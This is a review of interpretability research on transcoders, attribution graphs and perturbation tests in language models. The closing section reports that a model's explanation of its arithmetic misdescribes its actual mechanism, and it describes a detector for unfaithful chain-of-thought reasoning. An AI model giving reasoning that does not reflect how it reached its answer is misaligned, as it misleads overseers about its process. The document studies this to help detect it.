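Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, avoid this uncertainty by setting the weights of a small model by hand. It has two MLP layers, a residual stream and no attention. Its four inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

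- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). For the input (1, −1, −1, 1), e and h are 1 and f and g are 0, so i is 1. If c and d are equal, g and h are both 0 and i is 0. Every input and neuron has its own direction in the residual stream, so nothing is in superposition.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both MLP outputs perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. The eight features formed a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four detected that a pair was equal and cancelled the corresponding outputs. PLTs trained on the same data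 also had no error, but their second-layer features took e, f, g and h as input, as the model's own neuron did.

A graph from this CLT would show the inputs causing e, f, g and h, and separately causing i. Setting e to 0 between the two layers on the input (1, −1, −1, 1) shows that this is wrong. In the original model, the second layer then receives only h = 1, so i falls to 0. In the CLT, a first-layer feature has already determined the second layer's output, so i stays at 1.

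The sparsity penalty encourages this. A dictionary that copied the model's neurons would need three active features for (1, −1, −1, 1), with a total penalty of about 3λ, while the CLT uses one feature, with a penalty of about λ. The penalty depends on the length of a feature's joined decoder vectors, and joining N vectors of equal length multiplies the length by only √N, so extra decoder vectors add little. The tanh function reduces the penalty further. With c = 4, four features that each write to one layer with strength 0.1 have a combined penalty of 1.52λ, while one feature that writes to all four layers with that strength has a penalty of 0.66λ.

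A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can lower its sparsity penalty by merging repeated amplification across layers into one feature. The penalty is the same whether a later layer repeats what an earlier one wrote or computes something new from it, so the CLT can also lower the penalty by merging steps that compute something new.

A shallow network often needs far more units than a deep one, so the shortcut would require many more features on larger problems. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the model would need 21 neurons, while a lookup table would need 1,024 features for the true cases alone. But only one of those features would be active at a time, so the sparsity penalty would not rise, and the size of the dictionary would be the only limit. Lange and colleagues concede that a language model's inputs may vary too much for lookup tables to work. In that case, a CLT would have to represent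 the intermediate steps.

### Whether it matters if the outputs are right

In an online discussion of the work, one reader asked for inputs on which the CLT's output clearly differs from the original model's, and suggested inputs other than 1 and −1. The reader thought faithfulness matters only because an unfaithful circuit can lead to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

Such a failure is easy to construct. A feature could detect (1, −1, 1, −1) with an encoder vector of (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25) and a threshold of 0.75. Its activation is 1 on that input, and it is inactive on the other 15 inputs. If d changes from −1 to −0.1, then in the original model e is 1 and g is 0.1, so i is 0.1. But the feature's activation is 0.775, and it would write that value for i.

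The researchers liked the idea of testing unfamiliar inputs and thought it might be connected to their unexplained finding that CLTs fail on memorised sequences. But they did not accept that faithfulness is the same as generalisation. Two models could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, but a circuit taken from one would wrongly describe how the other works.

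Another reader suspected that a one-layer CLT could be faithful here, and asked whether the circuit would then matter. The researchers replied that the real circuit has two steps, so a one-step account can't be faithful, even if it reconstructs the outputs perfectly on every input. They said the purpose of a CLT is to show how the model solved the task.

A shortcut that works on every input is good enough for predicting a model's answers. It fails when someone intervenes on an intermediate step, as with e in the example, or wants to know whether the model computed an intermediate result.

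### Evidence from language models

Nobody knows the true circuit in a real language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for signs of the same bias. They trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the PLTs, which they also trained jointly across layers, every layer had a similar number of active features.

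They then compared graphs from existing dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, using news articles, hand-written prompts and memorised texts. All layers contributed comparably to the most likely next token with PLTs, whereas nearly all of the contribution came from features in the first two layers with the CLT. Different groups trained the two dictionaries, so training differences could explain some of this contrast.

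Their most detailed case is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The PLT graph contains features that promote any form of "sell" and others that promote present-tense verbs in lists of such verbs. The verb features aren't specific to the licence. They were active where expected in 11 of 20 new prompts with verb lists and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering them with a factor of −0.7 changed the prediction to "selling". Steering also turned present-tense verbs into participles in a made-up licence.

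The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph, where the main "sell" features receive their input mostly from features in the first two layers. The PLT graph suggests that general grammar and some memorised information together produce the word, while the CLT graph suggests pure memorisation. Steering shows that the language model responds to the verb features' directions, which supports the PLT account. But Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT graph could be accurate for this text and that the PLTs may have introduced steps the model doesn't take.

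Zhuo and colleagues found a milder version of the imbalance in Qwen3-8B. Their CLT averaged ten active features per layer, but the third layer had 13.8, although early layers are among the easiest to reconstruct, and the last layer had 0.9. They relate the high early counts to the argument of Lange and colleagues. But most of the middle layers had 12 to 14 features, and the count peaked in layer 16, as it did in a JumpReLU CLT. So in this model the CLT did not move most of its features to the early layers, and these counts don't show whether it left out any steps.

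*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* adds indirect evidence from two open CLTs, for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The more a feature writes to later layers, the less its encoder vector resembles that of any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The researchers take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but we would expect the same result if such features correctly combined the work of many neurons in several layers. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed CLT and PLT replacement models, they found the two broadly similar in faithfulness, so the case against CLTs as a whole remains unproven.

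### Changing the penalty or the connections

The most direct repair is to penalise the length of each decoder vector separately. The penalty for writing to N layers would then be about N times the penalty for writing to one, instead of √N times. Lange and colleagues considered this the most promising next experiment but had not tried it. Another reader had tried it while training CLTs for Qwen 3, and reported little change in how active features were spread over the layers. The separate penalties also made it harder to choose the constant in the tanh function. This informal test measured the distribution of features, but not whether the circuits became more faithful.

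A CLT could also write only to the next few layers. For a model with 80 layers and a limit of five layers per feature, this would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. A feature could still skip steps within its five layers, but it could not jump from the first layer to the last. Lange and colleagues proposed this without reporting results.

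*Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a CLT with few connections between its features. The features and connections are often interpretable, but in some cases feature splitting kept the dictionary from finding the direction that mattered for the computation. Having fewer connections doesn't help in those cases, because the features they join are the wrong units.

### Replacing features with transforms

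Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, question whether a transcoder is the right kind of substitute in the first place. In their view, transcoders break a computation into too many small pieces. Haiku's addition features, for instance, include separate ones for particular combinations of digits, while the model may be using a simple geometric operation on numbers. Their alternative, called a MOLT, replaces the MLP layer with

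f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) · Uₜ Vₜ x

Each transform t has an encoder vector eₜ and an offset bₜ that, with the activation function φ, determine when it is active, much as for a feature. An active feature writes along one fixed direction, but a transform multiplies the whole input by the matrix UₜVₜ, so the direction it writes along can change with the input. One transform could in principle turn the direction for any state into the direction for its capital, whereas a transcoder might need a separate feature for each state.

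For a given number of active units, the smallest MOLTs reconstructed the MLP output in the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. To measure faithfulness, Lindsey and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the original layer and its substitute, treating each Jacobian as a long list of numbers. This similarity is 0.58 for the absolute-value example at p. In 18L, it was substantially higher for MOLTs than for transcoders. It seemed to fall as transcoders grew but was more stable for MOLTs.

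Larger dictionaries can therefore improve reconstruction while faithfulness gets worse. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference between the architectures by rank, the number of independent directions in which a matrix can act. A transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian of rank 50 at most, however large its dictionary, while a single MOLT transform can have a rank of up to 512. The comparison therefore also favors MOLTs, because it counts an active transform and an active feature as one unit each, though the transform can do far more.

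MOLTs are also harder to use in a graph. A transform has no fixed decoder vector, so researchers need SAE features before and after the layer, and they label the edges between those features with the transforms that carry them. Some transforms have clear roles, but many edges pass through transforms that are active on words such as "is". In one case, a "France" feature activates a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, which adds little information beyond the two features.

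*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) introduced a closely related architecture, the Mixture of Decoders, whose transforms have full rank and share parameters. At the same sparsity, it is more accurate than transcoders with or without a skip connection. As with transcoders, this doesn't by itself show that the architecture uses the model's mechanism.

### Starting from the model's own neurons

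*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* suggests keeping the transcoder and changing where its training starts. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP layer's. The similarity was also about 0.3 using only the features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match a single neuron, but only about 0.05 using the rest.

Other tests gave similar results. When the researchers trained transcoders twice from different random starting points, most features that appeared both times were neuron-like. In one training setup, the encoder vectors of the other features often stayed close to their random starting values. These findings suggest that much of the dictionary reflects how it was trained rather than how the MLP layer computes.

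Some neuron-like features affect the model's output. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Transcoders have features that match these neurons, and ablating their contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

A similarity of 0.3 doesn't mean that a transcoder is 30% faithful. If Olah is right about superposition, part of the MLP layer's Jacobian is interference that a good dictionary should leave out. The measure also favours units that resemble neurons, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons, so a feature that correctly represents a concept spread over many neurons could score poorly.

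Before training, the researchers set each encoder vector to a neuron's input direction plus a little noise. After ordinary training, 92% of the encoder vectors had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron's input direction, compared with 11% after a random start. This is partly because they started near those directions, but the decoder vectors started at zero, and the share that resembled a neuron's output direction also rose from 12% to 93%. Training converged faster and left fewer features permanently inactive. The test used per-layer transcoders, so it doesn't address the shortcuts that a CLT can take between layers.

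## What perturbation experiments establish about a claimed mechanism

Researchers test whether an arrow in an attribution graph reflects a real influence in the language model by changing something inside that model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. If a graph has a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", weakening the "Dallas" features should weaken the "Texas" features and, through them, the prediction of "Austin". Better training may bring a transcoder closer to the MLP layer, but it can't show whether a particular arrow is right. How strongly a successful test supports the path depends on how the researchers make the change, how strong it is, and how many steps away they measure its effect.

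### Changing a feature inside the original model

A feature belongs to the dictionary, so the language model has no switch for it. Researchers instead change the MLP outputs to which the feature writes. If it has activation a and decoder vector d at some layer, multiplying its activation by M changes that layer's output by

(M − 1) · a · d

With M = 0, which is ablation, this subtracts what the feature wrote. With M = −1 it subtracts twice as much.

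Perturbing a feature of a per-layer transcoder takes only one such change. A CLT feature writes to many layers, and making the change at each of them while the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 1 to the output of each of layers 1 and 2, and the language model's layer 2 produces its 1 only because it reads the 1 from layer 1. Subtracting 1 at layer 1 then also reduces layer 2's output to 0, so subtracting another 1 at layer 2 takes that output to −1.

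Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching to avoid counting the effects of a change twice. They take the MLP outputs from an undisturbed run, add the change to each layer's output in a chosen range, and hold those outputs at the resulting values. Later layers run freely. This prevents double counting because no MLP layer inside the range can respond to the change. They also keep the attention patterns from the undisturbed run, so the experiment, like the graph, leaves out any effect that a feature has by redirecting attention.

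Researchers still have to decide where the range of layers ends, and no single range captures a feature's whole effect. Suppose they suppress feature A in layer 1, which activates feature B in layer 3, which in turn activates feature C in layer 6. If the range ends at layer 2, layers 3 to 5 can respond to the weaker B, so C may weaken too, but the intervention leaves out everything A writes to layer 3 and beyond. If the range ends at layer 5, the layers that would pass the change from B to C are fixed, so C can change only through what A writes to it directly.

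An alternative called iterative patching recomputes the features within the range, so that effects can spread there too. It repeatedly encodes and decodes with the dictionary, which lets errors build up. Effects within the range also spread through the replacement model rather than the original, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing a graph.

### Why direct edges almost always pass

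Suppose B has a pre-activation of 5, of which A contributes 4. If researchers ablate A in layers 1 and 2, B's pre-activation falls to 1. As in the acronym experiments, this result and the weight of the edge from A to B come from the same decoder and encoder vectors, so the result doesn't independently confirm the edge. The drop doesn't depend on any response from the language model's own MLP layers, which is why Ameisen and colleagues say the experiment gives the effect on B "for free".

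The real test begins with C, because B's effect on C has to pass through MLP layers 3 to 5 of the language model, which compute their outputs without the dictionary. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes two ways in which results beyond the patched range can contradict a graph. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or an indirect effect in the graph may not exist in the language model, in which case the graph is mechanistically unfaithful.

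Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, because reading an output token requires no encoder vector and no label. But an output change alone doesn't identify a path. On almost any account of the Dallas prompt, suppressing "Dallas" should make "Austin" less likely. Seeing which other groups of features stay unchanged is more informative. On the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, ablating either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a smaller effect on the other group. We would expect this if the two groups contribute in parallel, but not if one works through the other.

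### How strong the push is, and at which layer

Ablation often fails to change the model's answer. To get a clear effect, Ameisen and colleagues frequently set features to negative multiples of their original activations, and when they add a feature from another prompt, they often make it much stronger than usual. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, suppressed the "antonym" features, and added "synonym" features from an English prompt at six times their normal activation. Haiku then gave a synonym in the right language each time. Around four times normal activation was enough to switch the answer, with little difference between the languages.

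Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of steering strengths somewhat ad hoc, and suspect they need the extra strength because their experiments capture only part of a mechanism. Suppose the residual stream carries "Texas" with strength 10, where 4 comes from the features in the "Texas" group and 6 from error nodes and other features. Ablating the group leaves 6, which may be enough for the model to still output "Austin". Negative steering makes up for the incomplete group in this case, because multiplying the group's contribution by M = −1 leaves 2, and multiplying it by M = −1.5 leaves 0.

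A feature's activation is never negative on real text, so multiplying it by a large negative M can put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. Strong pushes in many different directions might disrupt the answer. If the answer changes only at M = −5, the features can affect it, but we don't know how much they contribute at their normal strength. The evidence is better when the answer changes to a specific word that the researchers predicted, since general disruption is unlikely to produce that word.

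The choice of layer raises a similar problem. In the acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues chose for each group the patching range that suppressed the logit most, and they say they typically try many layers and use the one with the largest effect. Searching helps because an unsuitable range can hide a real effect, but the largest of many results tends to be large even when there is no real effect. If a group has no effect and each of 15 independent ranges shifts the logit by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the biggest drop will average about 0.17. The remedy is to run the same search on random features, as Birardi and Paulo did in their experiments on state capitals.

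Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse. They usually perturb a whole supernode and check whether other supernodes and the output change in the expected direction. A graph makes much finer predictions, down to the effect of each feature at each layer on every other feature.

### What the broader measurements found

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. A feature's influence on the output predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the logit did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation did. The indirect paths in a graph therefore contain information about the language model.

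They also tested whether the graph predicts the effect of one feature on another. They ablated each feature from its own layer to two layers later, then measured the relative change in downstream features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, averaged over 20 prompts.

The correlation of 0.72 is a good result, but it doesn't test whether the graph gets the direction of effects right. Influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it only with the size of the effects, and a graph with every activation and suppression reversed would get the same score. The pairs also include features joined by direct edges, for which some agreement is nearly automatic, so a correlation for pairs at least two steps apart would be a stricter test. The correlation also covers only effects on features, not on the model's answer.

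A third measurement compared whole states of the two models. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed 18L and its local replacement model in the same way at one token position. For each model they subtracted the undisturbed activations from the disturbed ones, which gives the net change at every later layer. One layer after the disturbance, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The more detailed results put the similarity between 0.6 and 0.8. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 differ by

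2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

of their squared length, so the two figures together suggest that the replacement model's response has about the right size but a somewhat wrong direction.

The errors compounded over later layers. Errors in direction grew gradually, while errors in size could become severe, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalisation causes the size errors, because the original model rescales the perturbed residual stream while the local replacement model keeps the denominators from before the perturbation. Per-layer transcoders started with a lower squared error than the CLT, but in the largest dictionaries their errors grew slightly faster after several layers.

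Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decay seems at odds with the success of their steering experiments. Part of the explanation may be that the case studies are a weaker test, since they check whether a handful of groups go up or down, while cosine similarity compares the models' responses in every dimension. A step that spans a few layers is still more credible than a long path, unless someone has tested the far end of the path directly.

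### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues found that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their case studies from these successes. They present the case studies as proof that a mechanism exists in some contexts, but don't claim that it is general. Of the three mechanisms considered here, the two-step route from Dallas to Austin has the strongest support.

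The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both "Texas" and "say a capital" lead to "say Austin". The researchers labelled and grouped the features before they measured any effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to suit the results. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". The answers also changed sensibly. Without "Dallas", Haiku named other state capitals, and without "say a capital", it gave completions that were not capitals.

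In the most convincing experiment, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the middle step. They took the "California" features from an equivalent prompt about Oakland, added them to the Dallas prompt, and suppressed "Texas". Haiku answered "Sacramento". If the "California" features merely promoted words connected with California, we might have expected Los Angeles or San Francisco. We should get "Sacramento" if the model combines a state with the request for a capital, and this effect extends well beyond the direct edges that pass perturbation tests automatically. In some similar swaps, the new features had to be added more strongly. None of those features represented a US state, and the researchers suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the circuit.

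The experiments show that Haiku will use a substituted state, but they don't measure how much of the answer comes through "Texas" on the undisturbed prompt. The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "say Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two routes coexist. Steering experiments by Birardi and Paulo on Gemma-2-2B and by Arora and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B support the substitution result, so it doesn't depend on one dictionary or one model.

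### 36 + 59

In the graph for "calc: 36+59=", Haiku computes the answer along parallel paths. One path handles the last digits and leads through the "6 and 9" feature to a feature for sums ending in 5. Another handles rough size and leads to a feature for sums near 92. The two combine to give 95.

Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of each group in turn. Suppressing a last-digit group on either number weakened the whole last-digit path and left the rough-size features mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features on either number did the opposite. These results support the claim that the paths are separate. Reversing the "6 and 9" features spread the answer over a range of about five numbers, as expected if the model keeps the approximate size but loses the last digit.

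The exact wrong answers are weaker evidence, because an explanation that fits one does not fit the other. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. It may have kept the rough size, which gives a number in the nineties, and added 9 to itself to get a last digit of 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues tell readers to treat such numerology skeptically. Separate paths predict only that the tens digit stays 9 and the last digit changes, and both answers fit that prediction.

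Perturbations also can't always correct a wrong label. When the researchers still labeled the "6 and 9" feature as a feature for sums ending in 5, this experiment would have seemed to confirm the mistake, because suppressing the feature on 36 + 59 should disturb the last digit under either label. A sum such as 32 + 63 separates the labels, because the answer ends in 5 but neither number ends in 6 or 9. The researchers also had trouble telling apart features for rough size at different scales. They ask how much worse the errors must be for dozens of similar features related to refusal, where nobody can check every possible input.

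A later experiment gives better support for the corrected label. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "6 and 9" feature was also active in an academic citation, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The text contains no plus sign and no 1959, so the model must supply 1959 from what it has learned about the journal. When the researchers replaced the "6 and 9" feature with one for "9 and 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A label based on simple sums thus correctly predicted a specific digit in a very different context. The experiment also tested later steps in the mechanism, because suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but its indirect effect through the features for sums was enough to change the prediction.

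The perturbation results don't show that lookup features are the best description of how Haiku adds. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, such as a helix of numbers, into separate features. Perturbing one feature can't easily show whether this has happened, because pushing the model's state along that feature's decoder vector would also move it within the geometric structure.

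### Rhymes chosen in advance

Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break before the second line. These features received input from features for the sound of "it" and led to features that promote "rabbit" at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the graph to show the model choosing a rhyme when it reached the last word.

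The researchers then suppressed these features or added others, which strongly affected the probability of the last word. They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" at each position in turn, and this had an effect only at the line break. This is a useful control because if the "green" feature simply promoted the word "green" wherever it was active, adding it later in the line should also have worked. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases.

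Some of these results show the limits of the experiment. After a first line ending in "light", adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. The intervention made Haiku write towards a word it would have had no reason to plan. One of the lines reported as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". Adding a word shows that the model *can* use information stored at the line break to choose an ending, but not how often it does so without the intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or the dictionary may have lacked the right features.

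Choosing the last word early would be only part of planning. In their later work on the Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen require that an internal representation cause a particular later word and also shape the words in between so that the later word fits. The 25 poems bear mainly on the first requirement. For the second, Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "like" in the carrot poem and found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the wording changed to suit "habit". When they changed the planned word and let Haiku rewrite the whole line, it often wrote a different sentence to fit the new ending.

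The rhyme claim is therefore well supported for the carrot poem, where interventions give some evidence for both conditions. It is less secure as a general account of how Haiku writes verse, and weaker still for other models. Hanna and Ameisen found features for a planned word such as "accountant" behind the choice of "an", but even the larger Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets, although they often identified a rhyme early.

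### Results in other models

The joint review reports that several groups rebuilt the method in 2025 and found that its graphs of small open models were generally sensible but had missing pieces and features nobody could interpret. Hanna and Mueller, for instance, studied Llama-3.2-1B on sentence openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may be either what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause, as in "the file was discarded". They found features that mark the end of a clause and the subject of a sentence, and intervening on these features changed how the model continued.

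Goodfire traced how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some features promoted larger numbers only when the first year ended in a number close to 11. Others promoted larger numbers whatever the year, which is often wrong but better than chance. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use here. Earlier work using other methods had described the same behaviour somewhat differently. The review attributes the narrow features to how sparse transcoders learn. The replication therefore confirms that the method finds relevant structure, but not that the model itself uses the features the method identifies. The replication is also not fully independent, because Anthropic researchers co-wrote the review.

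A more independent test comes from Carnegie Mellon University. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) looked for the features behind a fact by editing the fact:

1. Change a few of Gemma-2-2B's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris.
2. Compute a graph for the original model and one for the edited model, using the same CLT.
3. List the features that appear or disappear.
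4. Return to the unedited model and use constrained patching to strengthen the features that appeared, or to suppress those that disappeared.

If the features carry the fact, strengthening the first set should raise the logit of the new answer, "Rome", and suppressing the second should lower that of the old answer, "Paris". Friedman and Song tested this on 24 facts, comparing their selection with the same number of features chosen for high influence in the graph. They measured each logit relative to the average over the vocabulary. With the top 5% of features, strengthening their selection raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the most influential features. Suppression lowered the old answer's logit by about the same amount with both methods (42.4 and 41.3). After they filtered out features that had changed no more than features do on unrelated prompts, suppressing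 the most influential features lowered it clearly more than suppressing their selection (35.3 against 24.8).

Selecting features by influence was hard to improve on for finding those that support an existing answer, which supports the graphs. The absolute effects are best-case figures, because each set of features was tested at its best combination of strength and layers, with activations multiplied by as much as 8 or −8. But every set went through the same search over these settings, so the comparison between sets is fair. Changing a single feature rarely moved the logit much.

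Attribution graphs also capture less of the model's computation after the edit. On prompts about the changed fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, so error nodes accounted for much more of the computation. A few of the highest-ranked features recurred across about a dozen unrelated facts and had no clear meaning. Friedman and Song suspect that these features reflect the editing method rather than the facts.

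### From one prompt to many

Even a mechanism that has been well tested on one prompt may matter less on another. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the causal effects of connections between components in GPT-2 small vary across prompts. For each connection, they replaced the value it carries on a prompt with its value on a contrasting prompt and recorded the change in the output. They computed these effects exactly, whereas most methods approximate them to save time. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half the mean effect.

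If a connection's effects across prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about one prompt in six has an effect below 0.5, and about one in 44 has an effect below zero. Edge attribution patching, a common method that estimates effects from gradients, often gave a standard deviation larger than the mean.

Méloux and colleagues then examined the circuits that such methods select for whole tasks. They drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts and ran the method on each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number that occurred in either. The average score over three models and three tasks was 0.56, which is what two circuits of 100 connections each would get if they shared 72. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with a score of 0.80, while some changes of method produced circuits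 with almost nothing in common. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its score under resampling exceeds 0.8.

These circuits consist of components such as attention heads, selected over many prompts, and the study didn't test transcoder features. An attribution graph is also meant to describe only one prompt, so variation between prompts doesn't make it wrong. But the variation matters when someone generalises from a graph. They should then repeat the perturbation on new prompts, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they tested the addition feature in a citation, and report how often it fails.

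### Checking written reasoning against a graph

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had reached its answer of 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for its answer contained the same parallel paths as before, so the explanation describes a method taught in school, not the mechanism the researchers had traced. The same problem arises with a chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A chain of thought is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, and one might hope to detect this by comparing the text with a graph.

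Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built a detector on this idea for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Tracing every token of a long text takes too much memory, so they select a few tokens in each sentence, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. They compute a small graph for each sentence and use a neural network to turn it into a vector. They take a second set of vectors from the model's activations on the same sentences. The detector compares how the sentences relate to one another in the two sets and treats a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithfulness.

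On four sets of questions, the detector was right in 69% to 78% of cases. A language model that judged only the written text was right in 53% to 74%. Removing the network that encodes the graphs lowered the detector's accuracy by 7 to 13 percentage points, so the graphs seem to contribute to its accuracy.

But the detector doesn't establish any mechanism. It was trained on human annotations, which depend on visible signs such as steps that seem to justify an answer chosen beforehand. Nobody intervened on the model to find out whether it had used the written steps. A mismatch might therefore reflect a topic or style that annotators tend to distrust. When Shen and colleagues trained the detector on one set of questions and tested it on another, it transferred well in several cases, which counts against this explanation. Transfer to or from the mathematical questions was much weaker, with most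 scores less than half of those achieved by training on the target questions. One could test whether the mismatch tracks unfaithful reasoning by changing the features behind a written step and checking whether the answer changes.
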